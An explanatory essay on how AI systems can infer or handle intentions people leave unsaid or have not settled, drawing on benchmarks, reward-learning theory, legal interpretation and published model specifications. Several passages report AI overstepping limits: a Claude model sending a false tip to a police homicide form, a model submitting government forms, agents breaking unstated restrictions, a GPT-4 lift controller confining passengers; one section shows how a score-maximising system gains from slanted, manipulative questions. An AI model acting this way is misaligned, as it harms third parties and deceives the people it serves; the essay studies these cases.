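Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had models interview people about subjects such as which articles they would like to read in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). The interviews often revealed more than people's own written instructions, and participants said that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. A new consideration may remind people of something they already want, or it may lead them to want something new. Checking the model's predictions against answers people give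 after the interview cannot show which happened, because the predictions would also be good if the interview had changed their minds.

### How to tell a report from a decision

It is hard to test whether the order of questions changes one person's answer, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. With many people, a developer can vary the order. Suppose she asks half of a large group of parents about poker for matchsticks just after a question about betting shops, and the other half just after a question about mental arithmetic. If 40% of the first half and 70% of the second allow the game, the order makes a difference for at least 30% of the parents, though she cannot tell which ones.

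Asking again a few days later is less informative than it seems. If a parent decided on Monday whether to allow matchsticks, he may remember his decision and give the same answer on Friday. His earlier behavior is better evidence of whether he had the intention before Monday. If he stopped a matchstick game last Christmas, a refusal on Monday is probably a report, but if he has happily joined in for years, it is more likely a new decision.

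| What the developer finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Earlier behaviour and differently worded questions all point the same way | He already had the intention |
| First answers depend on the wording, but he keeps to whichever he gave | He decided when asked |
| Answers keep changing, and his behaviour shows no pattern | He has no settled intention |
| What he says keeps changing, but his choices agree | He has an intention that he describes badly |

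Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. A developer who removes inconsistent raters is also choosing whose standards to use. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The raters who remained may have been more careful or merely stricter.

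### What the questioner owes

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. In their view, people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. All of these change, and people form them partly by interacting with others and with technology. A question is therefore an intervention as well as a measurement. They describe one step of an interaction as

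(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the system's action and m the way it presents information and choices. In the formula, the probabilities of the next state of the world, her next preferences and her next beliefs depend on all five. In ordinary reward learning, θ would stay the same whatever the system did.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits. For example, it should not set her passing wants against her values, and she should still endorse what happened afterwards. The second limit is weak on its own because the system may have shaped her judgment. An interviewer who talked a father out of his scruples about gambling could easily get his approval afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and one could require that the father would have accepted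 beforehand how he came to change his mind.

An assistant can't realistically avoid influence altogether. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule that allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. They expect this rule would often recommend doing nothing. An assistant that never asks about matchsticks still has to do something when the children get out the cards.

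When a question calls for a new decision, the questioner should make that clear. "Did you mean to rule out matchsticks?" can prompt the speaker to invent a past intention. The questioner could instead say, "You haven't said anything about matchsticks. Would you like to decide now?" The speaker also needs the relevant facts, a neutral description of the choice, and the freedom to leave the matter open. If he decides against matchsticks, the record should show this as a new decision, so that he can change his mind later without seeming to contradict himself.

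The wording matters more when a single system questions many people. A babysitter who asks a slanted question about gambling may influence one family, but a popular assistant that asks it could push thousands in the same direction. Its developers might then take the agreement as evidence of what parents had wanted all along.

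## Can AI models work out what was left unsaid?

A babysitter who grew up in the same town as the family rarely needs to ask whether a request to teach the children a game includes gambling. A language model has a similar advantage, because developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it by people who took the same things for granted as the family. That text describes far more parents who were dismayed to find their children betting than parents who were pleased.

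Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner that starts with only a person's choices must be given assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. A language model has already picked up many of these assumptions from its training text.

But people leave out of their writing whatever they expect readers to know, such as the assumptions behind Searle's order for a steak. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* that this context is therefore missing from training text. They also argue that safety training deals mostly with openly harmful wording and tends to overlook harm that a request only implies. The claim about training text seems too strong. A model can learn a good deal about diners' expectations from the many complaints in restaurant reviews, even though nobody writes that a steak should not arrive encased in concrete.

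Models understand many hints. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested 12 models on questions whose point depends on the situation. In one example, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?", and the model must pick the guest's meaning from five options, including "Please close the window." On 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the reading that most people had chosen 67% of the time, compared with 88% for the average person. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Arai and Ren picked these items partly for disagreement between models and people. Some mistakes came from reading too much into a remark. When an older sibling asked a struggling younger one, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people took it as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

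*Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) found that larger models came closer to how people interpret indirect remarks, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment". Participants also rated answers as more relevant when the prompt had directed the model to what the user was implying.

### Sharing a pair of earphones

Acting on a request takes more than reading it correctly. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) gave 16 models a set of 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. Each request had requirements that the user did not mention but the model could discover by exploring the phone.

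In one scenario, the user asks the model to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the user and colleague can wear one each and listen to a podcast. The phone is already playing the podcast through the user's own AirPods and has never been paired with the colleague's. It is set to stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel. The balance is at 0.85 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), so whoever had the left earbud would hear it much more quietly. To pass, the model must pair and connect the colleague's AirPods, switch to mono, set the balance between 0.45 and 0.55, and leave the podcast playing. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the model has to notice and restart it. In one recorded attempt, a model looked up the audio settings, corrected both and restarted the podcast.

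Most people who share earphones would want all of this, although the left-right balance is less certain. Some people shift the balance because they hear badly in one ear. They might want the model to leave the setting alone or to restore it afterwards, but the test requires neither.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%. GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario, so it often missed only part of what the user wanted.

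These figures do not measure how often models misunderstand ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model revise each draft scenario to make it harder, and kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This excluded requests that every leading model could handle, presumably including most of what people ask their phones to do. The models also could not ask the user questions.

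Among the 156 attempts that met some requirements but not others, a common fault was that the model acted without checking the calendar, the connected devices or the existing settings. A model may know that two people sharing earphones both want to hear, and still not check the audio balance.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Later models have the same difficulty with longer jobs. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an AI agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner has not thought of double charges, but his intention surely excludes them, just as the speaker's excluded dice.

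Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The first instruction stated at most two of them. When the instruction listed all five, eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, they completed between 3% and 28% at the first attempt. GPT-5.6-Sol's completion rate, for example, fell from 64% to 11%.

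Some of the hidden requirements are better examples of tacit intention than others. Liu and colleagues took them from the project rather than from a person. An owner might well agree that customers should pay once but have no view about some rule in an old record. The study measures how well agents discover what a job requires, which is only sometimes what its owner already intended.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 100 real coding sessions. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, but not the rest. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate mobile phones, includes both kinds of requirement in its tasks. Agents can infer some missing details, such as a regular habit, from a user's past activity, but they can learn others,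 such as what is special about today, only by asking.

In shopping tasks, too, the difficulty comes from having to infer requirements. *EComAgentBench* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% to 27.2% as the number of implicit requirements rose from at most one to three or more. Adding requirements that the shopper stated openly had no such effect.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what agents do when different parts of a request are missing. For *AM-Bench*, they adapted 48 computer tasks by removing the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In one scheduling task, for instance, they removed a ban on opening restricted material. They still judged the agent by the original request. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, each running in four software environments.

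| What the request omitted | Completed the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, and somebody would notice that. When the limits were missing, they finished as often as before but broke a limit each time, and a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

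Huang and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with people, so their results do not show that models have almost no sense of unstated limits. A temporary worker looking for a form may also open a private drawer if nobody has said it is private. None of the 2,880 runs without stated limits succeeded, which suggests that many of these limits were impossible to guess and so belong with the details that only the user can supply.

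### A speaker who means only what she says

Shared background suggests what a typical speaker means. The croupier who wants her children to learn the family trade is not typical, so someone who works for her has to learn not to assume the usual meaning. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this.

The models built structures from coloured blocks on the instructions of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which omitted a colour or a number. For example, after asking for three blue blocks, a speaker might ask for "two blocks" beside them. The natural guess is that these should also be blue. Such guesses were always right for Pia but right only four times out of 12 for Lisa. The models saw the correct structure after each attempt, so they could learn not to rely on the natural guess with Lisa.

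In a second experiment, a model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Since the answers to questions were always correct, asking was worth 5 points if the model then built properly. A guess that is right with probability p is worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points, which is less than 5 whenever p is below 0.75. Following the context was therefore worth 10 points with Pia, and with Lisa it lost about 3.3. A model that had understood the difference would have asked Lisa about nearly every omission and Pia about none.

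| Model | Followed the context with Pia | Followed the context with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The percentages come from the first experiment, in which the models could not ask questions, and the last two columns show the average number of questions per 20 instructions. All three models filled the gaps in Pia's instructions well. Claude handled Lisa's instructions exactly as it had handled Pia's, while GPT and Gemini changed some of their guesses. None of the models asked questions efficiently. GPT asked almost none, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa.

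People did better than the models, although the comparison is imperfect. Their confidence fell more than any model's when Lisa left something out. Half of them typed at least one question, even though they couldn't get an answer. Those 40 people asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models tended to reply that Lisa's instructions were less complete. Lisa and Pia had left out the same amount, but they differed in whether the context supplied it.

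These models were from 2025 and the game was very simple, so newer models may well adapt faster. The distinction will remain, because a model can't work out from general background knowledge alone whether it is working for Pia or for Lisa.

### Answering more than the question

A system can also infer more than the user meant. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to meet unstated needs like this. Before answering, a model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the user's need goes beyond the literal question. The estimate limits how many facts the system may look up, from none when it is below 0.2 to three when it is 0.6.

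Li and colleagues tested a system for working out unstated needs on 100 questions in a simulated town, and used a model to score how well each answer met the hidden need. The system averaged 0.804, compared with 0.733 for its underlying model using tools in the ordinary way and 0.223 for answers based only on what was already in view. The improvement was largest for questions about whether someone was available, but the system did worse than ordinary tool use on questions that concealed a further goal. Human raters saw no clear advantage overall and judged the system's answers less accurate, apparently because it said more and supported less of what it said.

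Moreover, Li and colleagues wrote the hidden needs themselves, so a high score shows that the system agreed with them, not that someone who had asked the question would agree. A person looking for Lin Wei may only want to leave an umbrella on her desk. The system can also look up Lin Wei's mood, which she may prefer that an assistant not share with callers.

### The false tip

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Presumably nobody had told the model not to send false tips to the police, because hardly anyone would think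 to.

The unspoken limit here was very clear. Whoever set the task would have said no at once if asked, however the question was worded, and so would almost anyone else. The intention was definite, and a stranger could have identified it without knowing anything about the people at Anthropic. The model almost certainly had the relevant background too, since its training text must have included a good deal about how police investigations work. It may have treated the form as an exercise and not considered that detectives would read it.

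The man who asked for a game protested as soon as he saw the dice, but here the correction came nearly twelve weeks after the model sent the tip. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A developer who relies on people to object when a model misreads them needs someone to be watching what the model does.

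Anderson also reports that, in a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That description suggests that someone had thought of the limit and that the model broke it anyway.

### What agreement between a model and a user shows

Suppose that 95 out of 100 parents object to dice for money and 50 object to poker for matchsticks. A model that always predicts an objection will be right about 95 parents in the first case and 50 in the second. If a test keeps only the questions on which at least four in five people agree, it drops the poker question, and the model scores 95%.

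Arai and Ren used this rule, keeping an item only if at least four of five people chose the same reading. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter required the reviewers of each scenario to be unanimous. Such rules are reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but they mean a high score supports identifiability only where people already agree. In those cases, the shared background serves as the stated assumption that lets a listener settle on one answer.

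Where people differ, a model can at best use background knowledge to infer how opinion is divided, not which view a particular speaker holds. If the speaker has never made up his mind, he has no view for the model to infer.

Wide agreement also doesn't establish what an individual intends. The croupier is one of the five parents who do not object to dice for money, so a model that assumes she agrees with the other 95 will misread her. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios may not reflect what people of other cultures and ages expect.

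A better test would use questions that divide people. An experimenter could record each parent's verdict on matchsticks in advance, then give the model the parent's request and some of the family's history. If the model predicted the verdicts more accurately than guessing the most common verdict for every parent, it would have learned something about what these particular parents wanted.

### Knowing what was meant and being moved to do it

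A model might work out what a speaker left unsaid and not act on it, just as a swindler may understand exactly what a customer means by "a reliable car" and use that understanding to sell him a bad one. Some of the failures described above look more like a failure to act on the speaker's meaning than ignorance of it.

Bila and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 reported much less confidence in its guesses when Lisa had omitted something. This suggests that it had detected the difference between the speakers, yet it never asked her a question when it could.

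In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the wording of the prompt had a large effect on how the same models performed. They told the models either to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing further, or to treat it as evidence of what the job required. On its first attempt, Kimi-K3 met 35% of the requirements with the first prompt and 69% with the second. It knew as much about software in both cases, so the first prompt had kept it from using much of what it could work out. Even with the second prompt, models did not always act on what they knew. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent never fixed a problem that its own check had printed.

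GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence*, but its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%. A drop that large is unlikely to reflect a loss of knowledge about phones and their owners. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that results like these may depend more on what developers emphasise in training than on general ability.

Ordinary training text may therefore give a model most of the background it needs to interpret a request without making it consistently inclined to serve the person who made it. That inclination has to come from later training, but if the reward depends only on the literal request, a teacher asked to show the children a game earns the same reward for bringing dice as for bringing ludo.

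## How can training targets be specified when intentions are partly open?

If the reward is to depend on more than the literal request, the developer has to decide how to handle parts of an intention that are hard to infer or still undecided. Suppose a father asks an AI assistant to teach his children a game. The assistant is choosing between poker for matchsticks, which the children would love, and ludo, which they would quite like. The father's past remarks about gambling can be read in two ways, and the invented scores below show how well each game would serve him under each reading.

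| Game | He minds only losing money (probability 0.7) | He minds all betting (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker for matchsticks | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Ludo | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### A single learned reward

A reward model trained on comparisons might recommend poker. Suppose a developer asks many parents to choose between poker and ludo. The 70% who mind only losing money pick poker, and the rest pick ludo. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores poker higher than ludo by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the comparisons do not measure how badly poker would suit some families. If the parents rated the games on a common numerical scale, ludo would score 4 and poker −5. A single score for each game would still not show how many parents had never made up their minds.

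This design therefore relies on all three tests. It gives every output a definite score, the data must identify the right score, and asking differently would produce a different reward.

The essay *How to specify an alignment target* divides the work into three steps: a general idea, a detailed specification that other people can discuss, and an encoding that a training process can use. In an early Anthropic project, the idea was a helpful and harmless assistant, and the developers skipped the second step. Their encoding included crowd workers' rankings of the model's answers. Before training preference models on those rankings, the developers trained them on public data from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange. The great attraction of this process is that it may preserve standards that nobody can state, but it also leaves a good deal to chance, because it may preserve standards that nobody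 chose.

### Goals about things nobody can see

Raters judge what they are shown, but people mostly want things they cannot observe directly. The father wants the children to enjoy the game, not merely to smile in the photographs. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In his example from *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an AI system has him rank several possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so he ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures of another include news photographs of mass graves, so he ranks it low. From these rankings, the system may learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported.

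Having a person rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures would not solve the problem, because the person cannot foresee all of an action's effects. They may also lack the concepts to understand those effects, just as people before modern science lacked the concept of genetic engineering.

Wentworth argues that people's goals depend on variables in their own models of the world. They infer most of these variables, such as other people's happiness, from what they see and hear. A person acts on her estimates of the variables, but her goals are about their actual values. An observer also cannot learn from her choices how much she values things she can never affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet. To help her, a system has to work out what in the world, if anything, each variable corresponds to. This is easy for "tree", because even an alien could recognise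 the pattern. But if a man wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy him. A system that adopts his model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to the ghosts' happiness.

The cook could face a mild version of this problem. She wants her soup to taste like her grandmother's. If her grandmother made it the same way for thirty years, there is a right answer, even if the cook's memory has drifted. But if the recipe changed every winter and her memory has blended the results, no soup her grandmother made matches what she has in mind. Studying how her grandmother cooked would not help, and she would have to decide what she wants now. The problem affects every design, since each has to describe outcomes in some vocabulary, but it matters less for everyday requests like the father's, because he and the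 assistant can both recognise a game of ludo.

### Staying uncertain and asking

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person and a robot. Both score according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these as it watches her. Because they share a score, both benefit when she teaches the robot what she wants.

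In the father's case, suppose that interrupting him with a question costs 1 point, and that he knows the answer and gives it truthfully. There is a 70% chance that he minds only losing money, in which case the assistant deals the cards. Otherwise it gets out the ludo board. Asking is therefore worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2

points, which is better than 4 for ludo or −5 for poker. If p is the probability that he minds only losing money, poker is worth 50p − 40 and asking is worth 6p + 3. Asking is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.17 and 0.98.

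The same argument gives the system a reason to accept correction. If the assistant has begun to deal and the father reaches for the off switch, he presumably minds betting, so stopping is better than carrying on. But the system has this reason only as long as it expects him to know better than it does. Suppose his answers are wrong with probability e, whichever reading is true. If the assistant follows them, asking is worth 7.2 − 17.4e. At an error rate of 10% the value is still 5.46, but above about 18% the assistant does better to choose ludo without asking.

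The assistant also defers less as it becomes more confident. Once p passes 0.98, it deals the cards without asking, even if that confidence came from a bad starting assumption.

This design handles poor identifiability better than a single learned reward does, because the system can act sensibly before it has the evidence. It needs answers stable enough to be informative. Above all, it needs the intention to be determinate, because the 0.7 is supposed to be the probability that something is true.

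### When neither reading is true

Suppose that the father has never distinguished losing money from betting, and nothing about him favours either reading. The assistant can still use 0.7 as a forecast that he would allow matchsticks if someone asked him to decide. But dealing the cards no longer carries a 30% risk of breaking an intention he already has, because he has none that settles the question. The −40 therefore needs a new justification, such as his annoyance at finding that a machine has decided for him.

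The assistant should also stop trying to settle the matter by observation. A learner that assumes one of the readings is true may become confident in one even if the father has no settled view. Suppose it expects a father who minds only losing money to allow matchsticks on 60% of evenings, and one who minds betting to allow them on 40%. This father decides each evening as if by tossing a coin. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of the first reading by 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. If the learner starts with even odds, there is a 48% chance that after 100 evenings it will assign a probability of at least 96% to one of the readings, purely because of luck. The developer can guard against this by including a third possibility, that the father has no settled view, and checking whether it predicts his behaviour at least as well.

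Asking is still sensible, but the question now requests a decision, and that changes what the system has an incentive to do. Suppose a slanted question would raise the chance of a "yes" from 70% to 90%. If there is a hidden truth, the slant is costly. The extra 20 percentage points all come from cases in which he really minds betting, so asking is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −1.6

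points instead of 7.2. But if his answer settles the matter, then every "yes" makes poker worth 10, and the slanted question is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4

points. A system that maximises its expected score therefore has a reason to ask honestly in the first case and to manipulate him in the second.

So besides rewording the question, the developer should make sure that the system's reward for asking doesn't depend on which way the father decides, and that the system can't choose the phrasing that scores best. Until he decides, the system should prefer ludo, which is acceptable either way. Because deciding takes more effort than reporting an existing intention, the system should ask him to decide only matters he would want to decide himself.

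### Who fills the gaps in a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not say what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee is expensive. In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase that somebody later puts in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, although his contract mentions only boxes, because he knows that customs and courts add duties the contract does not list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need something like these customs and courts to fill in what their rewards leave out.

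When a court fills a gap in a contract, it sometimes works out what the parties meant, much as an assistant might work out that a father objects to dice. At other times the parties had no intention on the point. Under the commercial code that most American states have adopted, for example, two firms can make a binding sale without settling a price, and a court will then set a reasonable one. The court's answer counts because the court has the authority to give it and explains its reasons in public, and because its decision can usually be appealed.

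An assistant that fills a gap for a family has no such authority. It can imitate some of the safeguards by telling the father what it assumed and choosing something he can undo. That would be enough for choosing between two board games, but not for introducing the children to betting.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys ways AI systems could borrow legal methods when their instructions don't settle a case. A system could reason from past decisions, as judges reason from precedents. It could follow canons of interpretation, the standard rules about how to read a text and which other sources a reader may consult. Or it could appeal to general principles such as fairness, as Dworkin recommends. Precedents seem particularly useful for open intentions. Once the father has decided about matchsticks, for example, the assistant can treat a bet of raisins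 as the same case.

### Written specifications that call for judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both expect the models to use judgement in cases the documents don't settle. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It favours clear rules where mistakes would be so severe that predictability matters most.

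Claude's constitution covers tacit intentions in its account of helpfulness. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also respect "background desiderata", which are standards a user might not mention even if asked about their final goals. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep to the programming language she is already using.

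One of their examples also suggests how to treat an open question. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The user may have no view about bugs she hasn't heard of, and pointing them out leaves the decision to her.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes many of the Model Spec's provisions as defaults, meaning the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can change some defaults, such as tone, but others, such as truthfulness, change only with an explicit instruction. A model may therefore infer that a user wants a chatty answer, but not that a user wants flattering falsehoods. This is a sensible way to handle tacit intentions because it requires stronger evidence where a wrong guess would do more harm.

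In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If the father had complained about the lottery last month, the assistant could take that into account.

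A specification can also guide a system that has no reliable probabilities. In March OpenAI listed considerations for controlling side effects, such as avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises. An assistant that followed them would probably choose ludo or ask, because poker for matchsticks might be a bad surprise.

The same article argues that even a very capable model could not work out which trade-offs to make from "be helpful and safe" through intelligence alone. That seems right where people disagree about the trade-offs or have not decided on them.

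Written examples help only if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same one. For example, a model that learns not to teach children to play dice for money has learned little about whether it may teach them to play for matchsticks.

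### Reading a specification as a statute

If a specification relies on judgement, different models may interpret it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided to shut them in the lift for their own safety.

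To measure such differences, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution as rules. Five language models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share exceeded 85% for two of these rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

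These figures make the disagreement look larger than it may be. If each of the five models independently departed from a common answer 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous about half the time. He and colleagues also used entropy, a measure that distinguishes a lone dissenter from an even split:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of models that return verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

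The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the models to interpret them by the same method, trying 12 methods based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it broadly in line with its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules when no method was specified. For some rules, it fell under many of the methods, but for the rule about humanity's benefit, it fell under only a few. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made the verdicts more consistent.

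This is good evidence that instructions about interpretation can make a specification more stable. But one developer could have every model read "must not encourage gambling" narrowly, which would allow poker played for matchsticks, while another could have every model read it broadly, which would forbid it. Both would get perfect agreement. Someone still has to choose the method of interpretation, and if the rule's author never considered matchsticks, that choice may settle the question for the first time. Recording why the author adopted the rule would help. As He and colleagues point out, legislatures leave such records, but the writers of AI constitutions usually have not.

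### What people would want if they knew more

A developer could try to avoid these gaps by aiming at what people would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system should do, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, someone who knows the diamond is in box B serves him better by giving him box B.

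It is harder to settle whether the father would object to betting with matchsticks, because his answer may depend on what he considers first. If he first learns how gambling habits form, he may come to object, but if he first remembers happy evenings playing cards with his sister, he may not. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases, using "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would come to want and "muddle" for contradictions in it. He wanted the system to act where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, and to hold back where they don't.

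In theory, this proposal handles indeterminacy better than the other designs do. It does not require people's present answers to be stable, because it aims at what they would want if they were better informed. In practice, its weakness is identifiability, since nobody can observe the better-informed father or check a prediction about him. Even if he would accept matchstick poker after a year's reflection, an assistant that deals the cards tonight is not doing what he asked. Yudkowsky was writing about the future of humanity, though, rather than everyday requests.

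*How to specify an alignment target* classifies the proposal as semi-static, because people set up the process once and the AI then follows it indefinitely. Under a fully dynamic target, people can keep changing what the AI aims at. This suits open intentions better, because a person who has put off a decision must still be able to make it.

### No perfect feedback at any level

Uncertainty about the reward helps only if the system learns about the reward in the right way, and someone has to specify that way too. Abram Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that the original problem may return one level up. A developer who cannot write a perfect reward has the system learn one from feedback. She cannot write a perfect rule for interpreting feedback either, so she has the system learn that too, and then faces the same difficulty in specifying how it should learn the rule.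 People can give feedback on only a few of these levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others.

Demski calls the goal "learning normativity", where normativity means correct behaviour. His main example is how children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and cannot state most of the rules. A system that learned what people want in this way would not treat any feedback as final. People could mark their feedback as uncertain, and the system could later reinterpret it. They could also criticise how the system reached an answer without having to show that the answer was bad.

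Suppose the father said no to chess because he had a headache. An ordinary reward learner counts his refusal as evidence against chess. The system Demski wants could discover that he refuses everything when he has a headache, and reinterpret his answer. The father might also tell the system to stop inferring what he wants from whatever keeps the children quietest. The system should then apply that criticism to football as well as chess.

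Nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Demski sketched one based on quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options in a fairly safe set instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. His version would use the same procedure to choose the scoring rule and the safe set, but he found that it could not properly reinterpret feedback.

Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and readers disagree about the norms of fiction. The objection weakens the example more than the proposal, since a system could learn different norms for different settings, but it does raise a difficulty for open intentions. Reinterpreting the father's answer about chess is an improvement because his headache obscured what he wanted. If he has never decided about matchsticks,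 a system could reinterpret his remarks for years without getting closer to the truth. Demski's approach requires much less identifiability and stability than a fixed reward does, but it still needs some fact about which corrections are improvements.

### Matching designs to intentions

The choice of design depends on why the intention is tacit and whether the open part has an answer.

| Tacit intention | Example | Suitable design |
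|---|---|---|
| Inarticulable, with steady judgements | The cook's soup | A single learned reward, used only for soups like those she has tasted |
| Unstated and widely shared | Not sending false tips to the police | A written specification that calls for judgement |
| Definite, but different for each person | A father who already has a view about matchsticks | Uncertainty over rewards, with questions |
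| Definite, but hidden by unreliable answers | The refusal of chess during a headache | Feedback that the system can reinterpret, as Demski proposes |
| Unsettled and important to the person | A father who has never decided about betting | A request for a decision, with a safe choice in the meantime |
| Unsettled and minor | When a ball game has become too rough | Discretion, which the person can overrule |

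Coherent extrapolated volition is missing from the table because it aims at what people would come to want, not what they already intend. A modest version can still help with factual mistakes like Fred's. For example, if the father asks for a particular card game without knowing that half the pack is missing, the assistant should tell him.

A single request may need several of these designs. When the father asks for a game, a written specification can rule out dice for money, and a learned reward can help predict which permitted games the children will enjoy. If he probably has a view about matchsticks, the assistant can ask what it is. If he has none, it can offer him the decision and start with ludo.

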